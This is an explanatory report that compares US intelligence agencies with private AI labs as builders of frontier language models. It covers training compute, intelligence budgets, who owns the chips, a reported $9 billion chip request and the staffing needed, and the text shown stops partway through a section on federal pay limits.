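# Can government intelligence agencies build frontier language models? A comparison with private AI labs

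## What the question asks and what building a frontier model involves

A large language model is a neural network, a kind of program that learns from examples. Its developer trains it on very large amounts of text, and often images and code, to predict and produce language. Frontier models are those at or near the highest general capability reached at a given date. The companies that train them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are known as frontier labs. They sell to businesses, the public and governments, and intelligence agencies use their products. It is not obvious why an agency with a secret budget and a large staff of mathematicians would use a company's model instead of building its own, and some people suspect that the agencies have built one.

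Most such discussion centres on the US National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence (foreign communications and other electronic signals) and helps defend the government's most sensitive networks. Each day it collects signals ranging from intercepted messages to the emissions of radars and weapons systems, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026). David Imbordino, who heads the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said that volume "has always been a problem" and that AI could let analysts sort far more of the material. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources abroad, carries out covert action and writes analysis for the president and other policymakers. Both belong to the intelligence community, a group of eighteen US agencies that also includes the operators of spy satellites and the intelligence arms of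 the military services.

Britain divides the work similarly between GCHQ, for signals, and the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), for human sources. Canada, Australia and New Zealand each have a signals agency that works closely with the NSA and GCHQ in the Five Eyes alliance. France's DGSE combines both kinds of collection, and Israel has a military signals unit, Unit 8200. China's nearest counterpart to the CIA is the Ministry of State Security, and Russia has several services with overlapping duties. Most public evidence about agencies and language models is American. If the NSA cannot do something, its smaller allies probably cannot either, but American evidence is a poor guide to China, where the state has other means of directing companies.

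### How developers make a frontier model

Developers begin by gathering an immense number of examples from across the internet, removing duplicates and harmful material, and putting the rest into a form that a network can process, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Meta trained Llama 2, a model from 2023, on two trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Two executives of Kingfisher Systems, a contractor, estimated in a Lexington Institute guest essay, *Intelligence Community Search For A Large Language Model Poses Unique Challenges*, that a collection of that size would take about 800 million news articles.

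Pretraining comes next and gives the model its broad knowledge. A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, which is a number that starts out random. For each stretch of text, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. An algorithm compares that output with the token that actually follows and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. If the network gave "Paris" a 5% chance after "The capital of France is", the adjustment raises that probability. Over trillions of tokens, these adjustments encode a great deal of grammar, factual knowledge and programming technique in the weights. The result is called a base model. Anyone with enough chips can run and change it if they hold its weights, but otherwise they depend on someone who does.

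According to Bengio and colleagues, pretraining takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks AI development, reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that such chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that a single company in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them. In practice, an agency training a frontier model would have to draw on the same supply as AI companies.

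The usual measure of a run's size is its training compute, the total arithmetic that goes into the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest known run that Epoch AI lists is the one behind Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A number like that means little until one turns it into machine time. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a formula that does so:

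chip-hours = training compute ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

The Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak a chip reaches in practice, and Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining. At 30%, a run of Grok 4's size needs about 470 million chip-hours. That would take one H100 more than 50,000 years, or 200,000 of them a little over three months. The actual requirement would be somewhat higher because the later stages of training run at lower utilisation.

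Labs use many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3, so a million of those chips count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is based on chip specifications, and actual performance can differ. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

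A base model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions or work through hard problems. Developers add those abilities in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring process rates them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models use more computing power to write out intermediate steps before they answer. They also call post-training highly labour-intensive, although synthetic data generated by algorithms is reducing the labour.

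AI labs spend most of their research compute on work other than the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to those final runs. The rest paid for trials at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Some chip time is also lost to failed jobs and debugging. Stock-exchange filings from two Chinese developers suggest a similar pattern, with final runs taking about 12% of research compute spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. Three companies are a small sample, and the error bars are wide. Still, an agency that budgeted only for the final run would underestimate its research compute costs by a factor of roughly four to ten.

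A latecomer could perhaps skip some of the experiments by reading publications, hearing rumours and studying the leading models' outputs, and so avoid paying to discover which ideas fail. Denain and Wu point out that MiniMax's higher share fits this account but Z.ai's does not, so the evidence is thin.

Labs run these experiments because a mistake in a long training run is so expensive. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast that a lab wants to be sure it has "algorithmically got the right thing" before it commits to a long run. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, quotes him and also gives Grok 4 as an example of size not being enough. xAI had pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet it was not rated much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that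 it lacked the other labs' algorithmic improvements. If they are right, a government could buy a very large number of chips and still end up with a mediocre model.

After training, developers build a system around the model, with an interface, filters and tools such as web search. People or other programs then run the model to get answers, which is called inference. Inference is a large expense for a company. OpenAI serves around one billion people, and Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and the rest to research and training. An agency has far fewer users. Unless it ran large numbers of automated agents, it could do without most of the capacity that a lab uses to serve customers. This is one of the few advantages the state has over private labs.

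### Four abilities that are easy to confuse

When officials or reporters say that an agency "has" a language model, they may mean that it can run a company's model, has adapted one, has trained one from scratch, or leads the field. The four differ greatly in difficulty.

Running a company's model requires the least from an agency. The agency may use the model through a company-controlled service or install a copy inside a government network. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that "access" can also mean permission to use a model for security testing. The agency needs no training data and no researchers who know how to pretrain, but it may have little control. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost the use of Anthropic's Mythos 5 during an export control dispute between the company and the Trump administration. An agency's name on a tool does not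 prove that the agency built the underlying model. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024) describes Osiris, a CIA tool that summarises publicly available material and answers analysts' queries, but that description does not show who trained the model.

Adapting a model means fine-tuning it for the agency's own work. AFCEA, an association for people in military communications and intelligence, compares a base model to a genius fresh out of college who knows nothing about the intelligence world. The training it describes starts with unclassified military material, which teaches the model how to structure a brief or answer a request for information. To fine-tune a model, the agency needs either the weights, which it can download if the model is open-weight, or help from the company that owns them. Fine-tuning takes far less computing than pretraining and can work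 with small data sets. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by stronger ones. However, most of the resulting model's general ability comes from whoever pretrained it.

To train a model from scratch, an agency would start from random weights and carry out every stage itself. The difficulty depends greatly on the model's size. Matching a past frontier model also gets easier over time. OpenAI took 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. By December 2025, a single Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could do 23 training runs of that size every month, according to Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. A state that secured a small part of such a site for a few months would have enough computing power to train a model of GPT-4's scale, but it would also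 need the data and the people.

Leading the field is harder because the frontier keeps advancing. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, an agency that matched the largest training run and then stopped scaling up would be at a fifth of the frontier's scale after one year and a twenty-fifth after two. Distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", is a cheap way to catch up. But as Bengio and colleagues point out, it cannot directly advance the state of the art, because the teacher must already exist.

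People have used the word "build" loosely since early in this discussion, which has caused confusion. In September 2023 Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that the agency might seek to build a large language model, because the leading commercial ones did not suit intelligence work. That could mean anything from fine-tuning an existing model to a full training programme. The Kingfisher executives took it to mean training from scratch, and argued that the government could easily find the money but would probably fail for lack of data and talent. Their company was offering to supply both, which is reason to treat their diagnosis with some suspicion.

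### Three questions, and one official's answer

People who ask whether the government could build a frontier model may be asking whether agencies are secretly ahead of the companies now, or whether they could match the companies with the money, staff, chips and legal powers they have today. They may also be asking what would happen if the state made it a national priority and pooled the country's chips and researchers in one programme. These questions can have different answers, since an agency could be well behind and unable to catch up on its present budget even if its government could assemble a leading project. They also require different evidence. A claim of secret leadership has to be checked against traces such as chip purchases, electricity use and the movements of researchers, while a claim about present means requires comparing resources. For a national effort, there are only precedents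 and estimates.

Gilbert Herrera, the NSA's director of research, told WIRED in 2024 that the agency could not have created the large transformer models, the type of network behind today's language models. He cited the law on what data an intelligence agency may use and the NSA's budget. Herrera took over the Research Directorate in 2021 after almost 40 years at Sandia National Laboratories, a federal nuclear science laboratory, according to The Record's *The NSA's research chief on emerging tech* (2023). The directorate is the largest in-house research group in the intelligence community, according to the NSA's *The Cutting Edge of Classified* (2024). Part of its job is to follow academic and industrial research so that new technology does not surprise the agency.

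His other interviews fit that answer. In 2023 he told The Record that AI was developing "much faster than I ever expected". In 2024 he told MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, that large language models cost a great deal to make and very little to use, and he described ChatGPT as a fundamental change in the field. A research chief whose own staff had already built something similar would have had less reason to be surprised. This is weak evidence against a secret lead, though, because he could not have disclosed a classified model and might have said the same things if one existed.

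Herrera's answer is best read as a 2024 claim, by someone in a position to know, about what the NSA could have done up to then. It does not cover a national effort with new money and new law. It also conflicts with the Kingfisher essay, which says the government could pay without difficulty, though the essay considers the whole US government and Herrera was speaking of one agency. The NSA's more recent statements are consistent with his view. In August 2026 its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One. One would expect this from an agency that relies on companies, although an agency with its own model might also want to examine everyone else's.

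His two reasons may not hold equally well today. Frontier training runs have kept growing, so a budget that was too small in 2024 falls even further short in 2026, unless the agency's funds or access to chips grew about as fast. The legal obstacle does not grow with model size in the same way, and Congress could remove parts of it without funding more chips.

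## Money and computing power

Herrera said that the NSA's budget was too small to create a large model, while the Kingfisher executives said that the government could easily find the money. Published figures are consistent with both claims. The United States funds intelligence through two programmes. The National Intelligence Program funds work for the president and other policymakers, including the CIA's and most of the NSA's, and the Military Intelligence Program funds intelligence for the armed forces. For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the administration requested $81.9 billion for the national programme, according to *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence community. It requested $50.0 billion for the military programme, according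 to the *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The two requests total $131.9 billion.

ODNI publishes only a total, so outsiders cannot tell how much the NSA receives. An even split of both programmes among the eighteen agencies would give each $7.3 billion. The NSA is among the largest and probably gets much more, but it competes for money with the operators of expensive spy satellites. The two programmes may not cover all secret spending either. The Congressional Research Service counted $89.9 billion for "classified programs" in the Pentagon's request for fiscal 2025, about a tenth of the request. Some of that money probably goes to intelligence agencies through the Pentagon's accounts, so adding it to the $131.9 billion would probably count some spending twice. Still, those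 accounts could fund a large AI purchase without the public knowing.

### One lab's bill

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure between January and June 2026, nearly four times the $2.334 billion it spent in the same months of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Doubling the 2026 figure gives about $17.9 billion a year, or 14% of the two intelligence programmes combined. That is probably too low, because spending rose quickly within those six months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic's compute bill would double from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. At the second-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend $24 billion a year, or 18% of the combined programmes.

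OpenAI's compute bill is larger. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That equals the budget request for the Military Intelligence Program. An agency would need less, because about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to answering users. If that share stayed the same in 2026, the rest would cost about $25 billion, or 19% of the combined programmes.

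The intelligence community could pay for one leading lab's research and training compute if it cut everything else it does by about a fifth. The NSA could do so alone only if its undisclosed share of the budget were well above $25 billion. These figures support the Kingfisher executives' view of the government as a whole and Herrera's view of the NSA. The NSA's chances were better when Herrera spoke, because OpenAI's research compute cost about $5 billion in 2024 and the cost of keeping up has risen roughly fivefold in two years.

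Companies can pay such bills with money from customers and investors. Anthropic had $16.286 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, fourteen times as much as a year earlier, and EconoTimes puts its operating loss at $693 million. The company has also applied to sell shares to the public (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026) and may spend part of the proceeds on infrastructure. An intelligence agency earns no revenue from a model, so every dollar it spends on chips must come from Congress or be diverted from other intelligence work.

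The intelligence budget is not growing much either. The administration had requested the same amount for the National Intelligence Program a year earlier, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2026 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2025). If OpenAI tripled its spending once more, it would spend $150 billion in 2027, more than both intelligence programmes together. Epoch AI doubts that labs can keep growing this fast for many years, because the supply of chips and data centres cannot keep pace. But even if the labs slowed down considerably, their spending would still grow faster than a flat budget.

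OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from larger companies, which spend even more. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together planned $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*. Capital spending covers everything these companies build and equip, not only AI data centres. Microsoft alone planned to spend $190 billion, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned to spend up to the same amount. Either sum is over 40% more than the two US intelligence requests combined. Meta's planned spending would also exceed the combined requests at the top of its range, $145 billion.

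### What stops agencies from moving the money

An agency head cannot put a fifth of the intelligence budget into chips without the approval of Congress, which appropriates most of the money one year at a time and must also authorise intelligence activities in law before agencies can spend on them. The House Intelligence Committee approved an authorisation bill for fiscal 2027 in July 2026, with AI among its priorities, as Vance reported in *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (2026). In December the bill had not yet become law and was part of the annual defence policy bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

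When Congress fails to agree on a budget in time, it passes a stopgap law called a continuing resolution. Such a law normally holds agencies to the previous year's rate of spending and bars the Pentagon from starting new programmes. These limits make it hard for an agency to build a computing cluster several times larger than its last one. In fiscal 2025 the military spent a whole year under a stopgap for the first time, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

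Fiscal 2027 also began under a stopgap funding law, which apparently ran to 11 December 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), dated 8 December, would extend it to 19 March 2027, almost halfway through the fiscal year. Congress can write exceptions into these laws, and the same amendment would let the Navy spend at an extra yearly rate of $8.1 billion on Columbia-class submarines. A stopgap can therefore include enough money for a large chip order, but someone has to persuade legislators that the need cannot wait.

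One-time grants only partly avoid the yearly budget cycle. In 2025 Congress gave the Pentagon extra money through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending measures by simple majority. Almost a year later, the Senate Appropriations Committee complained that the Pentagon had committed only half of that money. Even if an agency spent a grant promptly, it would own one generation of chips and still need money for electricity, staff and the next generation. Nvidia typically releases a new chip every year, and an agency that wanted to stay at the frontier would need a budget that rose every year. The committee said of its own priorities, "None will be achieved by one-time infusions of cash alone," and the same applies to staying at the frontier.

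The war with Iran has made the competition for money worse. The United States began military operations in February 2026, and by May the Pentagon put their cost at $29 billion, which it said was incomplete. Lackey (2026) explains in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that the military buys most AI software for its commands from operations and maintenance accounts, which also pay for training and repairs. The war had drained those accounts, and the head of the Navy said the service was already cutting exercises and flight hours. Lackey acknowledges that his company sells planning software to the military and would gain from more AI funding, but the underlying figures come from officials. The shortage he describes came just as the president ordered the security agencies to adopt AI faster.

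Legislators also have other priorities for new defence money. The Senate's bill for fiscal 2027 would provide nearly $1.1 trillion for the Pentagon and the intelligence community, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. The bill includes $47.2 billion for munitions, $42 billion for ships and $35.6 billion for air and missile defence. These programmes have factories in particular states and lawmakers who defend them, but few people could argue publicly for a secret training cluster.

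The largest obstacle may be that companies now reserve computing power years ahead. A buyer with only one year's funding has to wait behind them and pay more. In April 2026, Anthropic signed deals with Amazon and Google for several gigawatts of additional capacity, to be delivered over multiple years. Tom's Hardware reports that Google's cloud business had $460 billion of unfulfilled contracts, about twice as much as at the end of 2025. Microsoft expected to remain short of capacity through at least the end of 2026. By May, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year.

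A lab can sign such a contract and plan to pay with revenue it hopes to earn, and its investors lose money if the revenue never comes. A US agency generally cannot promise money that Congress has not yet appropriated. It can sign a multiyear contract if Congress gives it special authority, as Congress has done for munitions. But the Senate Appropriations Committee warned the Pentagon against treating these contracts as a solution for every programme, because each one commits part of future budgets. The committee was especially wary of using them for programmes without a mature design. Frontier AI would do badly on that test, since nobody can specify in 2026 what a leading model will require in 2029.

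Congress could remove these obstacles by setting up a fund with several years of money and permission to sign long-term contracts. It has spent larger sums on matters it considered urgent. But this would be a national decision that no agency could make alone.

### Who owns the chips

Governments used to own a much larger share of the world's AI computing capacity. Companies' share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI. In 2019, many of the leading machines, including the Energy Department's Summit supercomputer, belonged to government and academic laboratories. Since then, private capacity has grown 2.7-fold a year and public capacity 1.8-fold.

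Dividing one growth rate by the other gives the speed at which the gap widens:

2.7 ÷ 1.8 = 1.5

The ratio of private to public computing capacity grows by half each year, doubling about every 20 months. If companies owned four times as much capacity as the public sector in 2025, they would own six times as much in 2026 and nine times as much in 2027. Their share of the combined total would rise from 80% to 86% and then to 90%.

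The ownership shares imply a slower change. If everything that companies did not own is counted as public, the private-to-public ratio rose from 2:3 in 2019 to 4:1 in 2025, a sixfold increase, or about 35% a year. The two calculations need not agree exactly, since some systems have mixed owners and growth rates fitted to several years of data smooth out year-to-year changes. By either calculation, the public sector has been falling behind quickly while buying a lot of chips. At 1.8-fold growth a year, its capacity would have increased about 34 times between 2019 and 2025.

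The "public" category includes universities and civilian research agencies, so intelligence agencies own only part of it, perhaps a small part. But Epoch AI compiles its database from announcements, press reports and similar sources, so a secret data centre would not appear in it. The figures are therefore weak evidence of what any one agency owns. They do show that an agency can no longer expect to borrow a frontier-scale machine from elsewhere in government.

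Epoch AI also estimates how many chips the main companies owned or used at the end of 2025, but stresses that its figures for individual labs are tentative.

| Company | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | Chips owned; Google DeepMind probably uses slightly less than half |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | Chips owned; much of the capacity serves advertising and content feeds |
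| OpenAI | about 1.7 million | Chips used, mostly rented |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Chips used, mostly rented |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Chips used, mostly at its own sites |

By then, manufacturers had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s worldwide. Perhaps only 16 million were running, because chips take time to deliver and install. The five frontier developers probably used less than half of the total. An agency could in principle use the remaining computing power, but it would have to outbid the cloud customers and less prominent AI developers who are using it.

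The leading labs are also taking a growing share of the chip supply. OpenAI has roughly quadrupled its capacity each year. It had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 400,000 a year later. World capacity tripled in 2025. If the top two labs held 20% of the world's chips and quadrupled their capacity each year while world capacity tripled, their share would reach 40% after about two and a half years. An agency that waited would have to compete for chips with two very large buyers that already had long contracts.

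Some governments have responded by building computing sites with companies. The biggest planned site in Epoch AI's database is a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 intends to build and operate with American firms by about 2030. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that it could hold 20 million H100-equivalents, as many as the world had bought by the end of 2025. France has a planned 1-gigawatt site that Mistral, a French AI company, may use. Such deals give a state some influence over a large facility, but much less than ownership would, and they do little for an agency that needs a sealed building and staff with security clearances.

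### The $9 billion request

In May 2026, current and former US officials disclosed that the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced AI chips for the intelligence agencies. The fullest public account is The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. The agencies had not set aside enough money in earlier years for data centres that could house the newest chips. New models also needed far more computing power than many experts had expected a year or two earlier.

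The shortage was mainly of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell superchip, which joins Blackwell AI chips to a general-purpose processor. The newest versions of ChatGPT required it. The CIA, the NSA and other agencies had too few of these chips on their classified networks, which made it harder for them to test or use those versions for secret work. Anthropic's Mythos model ran more efficiently on the new chips but could also run on the previous generation, which was one reason the White House let the NSA keep using it during the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

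Intelligence agencies can process secret material only on the chips already inside their classified data centres. These are separate from commercial sites and have stricter security rules, and their networks never connect to the public internet. Amazon Web Services runs most of them. When chips run short in one building, the agencies cannot move secret work elsewhere, as a commercial cloud company often can.

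Amazon also cannot simply install the new hardware in its old racks. Grace Blackwell systems use a lot of electricity and need specialised liquid cooling, so an older site may need new power and cooling equipment first. A company cannot quickly convert an unclassified data centre that already has this equipment, because the building must also meet the security rules. The agencies would therefore have faced a significant delay even if Congress had approved the money at once. Amazon announced a $50 billion expansion of its government cloud services in 2025, which may eventually help. Analysts could meanwhile do some of their work on unclassified networks, but former officials warned that this could expose secrets.

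The administration moved $800 million from other purposes to buy computing capacity without waiting for Congress to act on the whole sum. A White House spokesperson, Steven Cheung, attacked the report for its "selectively sourced, unverified claims" and would not discuss the shortage. The report relies on unnamed officials, some of whom may have wanted to build support for the request. But it fits what is known about the agencies' dependence on commercial cloud networks, and the officials described details that would be odd to invent.

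The $9 billion that the intelligence agencies wanted for their whole catch-up effort is a large sum for an agency but small by the industry's standards. Anthropic spent almost exactly that much on computing in the first six months of 2026. The four biggest-spending technology companies planned to spend that much every four and a half days. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its planned spending for the year, nearly three times what the agencies wanted, to higher prices for memory chips and other components.

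There is no public sign that Congress has approved the $9 billion. The nearest candidate is an $87.6 billion request for extra funding that the White House sent to Congress on 24 June 2026, partly to cover costs of the Iran war. The Office of Management and Budget's *Letter to the Honorable Mike Johnson* (2026) lists $12.1 billion for "other classified programs" and $5.1 billion for cybersecurity and autonomy, but does not mention AI chips. *War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, assumes that only about $1 billion of the classified line relates to the war. On that assumption, the rest would go to secret purchases and other intelligence work, which could include the chip money, though that would take up three-quarters of the classified line.

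The Department of War described $11.6 billion of the request as money for "digital and battlefield dominance", which includes advanced computing, drones, satellite networks and cyber defence. That total is close to the sum of three published lines, for cybersecurity and autonomy, for drones, and for tracking targets and moving data through space. Advanced computing would fit most naturally in the first line, but that line is $5.1 billion, too little for a $9 billion order. If the chip money is in the request at all, most of it is probably in the classified line.

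Lawmakers also lacked information. Members of the House defence appropriations subcommittee reportedly asked for more detail at a closed hearing on 1 July. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Supplemental Budget Request* (2026), the published documents do not show whether the administration had also requested some of the items in its regular budget. The report lists the annual defence bill, a separate bill and budget reconciliation as three ways to provide the money. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still arguing for the request before the Senate Appropriations Committee on 21 July (Olay, *Hegseth, Caine testify in support of supplemental budget request*, 2026). By early December, Congress had not passed a full-year defence bill. It could also have approved the money in secret, since it sets the details of intelligence spending in classified annexes.

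### What $9 billion could train

If Congress approved the $9 billion and an agency used it to train a model, the maximum size of the model would depend mostly on the price of chips and on how much money was left after paying for buildings, power and cooling. This report assumes that 80% of the money, or $7.2 billion, would buy computing hardware, which is a generous share for a classified site that needs new cooling and electrical equipment.

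Epoch AI's database lists a planned Oracle cluster of 131,072 Nvidia Blackwell B200 chips, with hardware worth an estimated $6.6 billion, or about $50,000 per chip. The cluster would equal about 300,000 H100s, so each H100-equivalent costs about $22,000. At that price, $7.2 billion would buy about 143,000 B200s, or 325,000 H100-equivalents. These B200s would need roughly 290 megawatts of power capacity.

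A B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. If the chips reached 40% of their peak speed and ran for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the result would be:

143,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP

The agency might well pay more. Chip rental prices rose in 2026, memory became more expensive, and a classified installation has costs that an ordinary cloud company avoids. If each H100-equivalent cost twice as much, the same money would buy about 160,000 and yield roughly 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Training at 8-bit precision would double either FLOP total, since the chips perform 8-bit operations twice as fast, but it is harder to keep stable. The assumed 40% utilisation is also slightly optimistic. Denain and Wu used 15% to 35% for pretraining, and at 30% both totals would fall by a quarter.

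On these assumptions, the cluster could match the roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4, and perhaps double it. The $9 billion would therefore buy an agency enough computing power for a training run at the mid-2025 frontier, provided that it had the data and researchers to use it well. The $800 million that the administration has already moved would buy only about 36,000 H100-equivalents, around 2% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, even if all of it were spent on hardware at the lower price.

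The largest runs of 2026 are harder to compare, because companies have disclosed little about how they train their closed models since early 2025. If the trend of fivefold growth a year continued from Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, the largest run would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026 and about 5 × 10^27 by December. The agency's 100-day run would then be between a ninth and a fifth the size of the largest one. The trend may overstate the gap, since labs now rely more on post-training. But OpenAI has the hardware for runs that large. The chips it had at the end of 2025 could have produced about 5.8 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days if used for nothing else, and the company expected to keep growing fast through 2026.

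In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The agency's whole cluster would be about that size at the lower chip price. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic is renting Colossus 1 and part of a second site for up to $15 billion a year, on top of a fleet of at least a million H100-equivalents. At that rate, $9 billion would pay the rent for about seven months. An agency would need at least $22 billion for hardware alone to own as many chips as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

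The cluster would also have to run experiments before the final training run. In the first year, a 100-day final run would leave 265 days for those experiments and take about 27% of the cluster's time. MiniMax, the Chinese developer with the highest known share, spent 23% of its research compute on final runs. If the agency needed as much experimentation as OpenAI did in 2024, it could give the final run only about 36 days, and the run's total compute at the lower chip price would drop to about 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

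According to the officials who described the request, the agencies wanted the $9 billion for chips to test the newest company models and run them on secret material, not for training, as the discussion above assumes. That work needs many chips close to the analysts who use them, in the classified data centres that hold the relevant intelligence. Pretraining needs a very large number of chips in constant, fast communication, usually in one place, so the purchase might not produce a single large cluster. Gathering the chips for a 100-day training run would take them away from the analysts whose shortage prompted the request. The run would also start late, because the classified sites would take time to build, and the resulting model would be further behind the frontier.

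## People and pay

An agency with enough chips for a frontier training run would still need people who had managed one, or something close to it. The Kingfisher executives pointed out in their 2023 Lexington Institute essay that the government would have to compete with companies for AI scientists. That competition has since become far more expensive.

### Whom an agency would have to hire

Private labs have built frontier models with fairly small staffs. According to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*, OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, the month before it released GPT-4. Anthropic grew from 85 employees to about 300 during 2023. Those totals include lawyers, salespeople and office staff.

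Both companies have grown a great deal since then. OpenAI had roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's current headcount has to be estimated from its filings. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reported staff spending of $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per employee per month, which implies about 5,300 people. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) put revenue per employee at $6.6 million over twelve months. At that rate, the company's nine-month revenue of $33.24 billion implies at least about 5,000 employees. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) gave a headcount of "more than 2,500" in August, which was probably out of date.

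Most of these people do not train models. Of the more than 500 jobs Anthropic was advertising in August 2026, about 90 were in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering. A single group, the ML Performance and Scaling team, trains the company's production models, according to Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)*. The NSA, with tens of thousands of employees, has enough staff in total, but it probably lacks a team like this one.

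Such a team knows many things that never appear in papers. A paper may include a model's size, design and number of training tokens, but it seldom shows which mixture of data worked best or which ideas failed. Some techniques that improve a small model do nothing for one a hundred times larger, or make it worse, and researchers can be sure only after training the larger one. A lab that has done this for years has private knowledge of many techniques that don't work.

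Much of the rest is judgement during the run. The model's prediction error normally falls smoothly, but sometimes it jumps. The team must then decide within hours whether the cause is bad data, a rounding problem or a faulty chip, and whether to restart from a saved copy, skip some of the data or adjust the weights in smaller steps. A cluster of 200,000 chips uses 4.8 million chip-hours a day, so even one lost day is expensive.

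Hardware fails often at this scale. In its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 H100 chips, or one about every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 200,000 chips would be interrupted about every 15 minutes. Engineers write software that detects a fault, replaces the machine and resumes the run with little lost time. Meta described its approach in outline, but an agency would have to write and debug its own version on its own hardware.

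Outsiders can rebuild this knowledge. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the leading American labs in early 2025 with a small staff, many of whom had studied only in China. It published much of its method, and an agency could learn a lot from those papers. But DeepSeek's researchers had first trained a series of weaker models and learned from each one. A new government team would probably need a couple of years of similar practice, unless it could hire people who already had that experience.

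### The federal pay ceiling

Most white-collar federal employees are paid on a scale of fifteen grades, each with ten steps, plus a supplement that depends on where they work. US law caps the sum of salary and supplement at level IV of the Executive Schedule, a separate pay scale for senior political appointees. Level IV is $197,200 in 2026, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX*.

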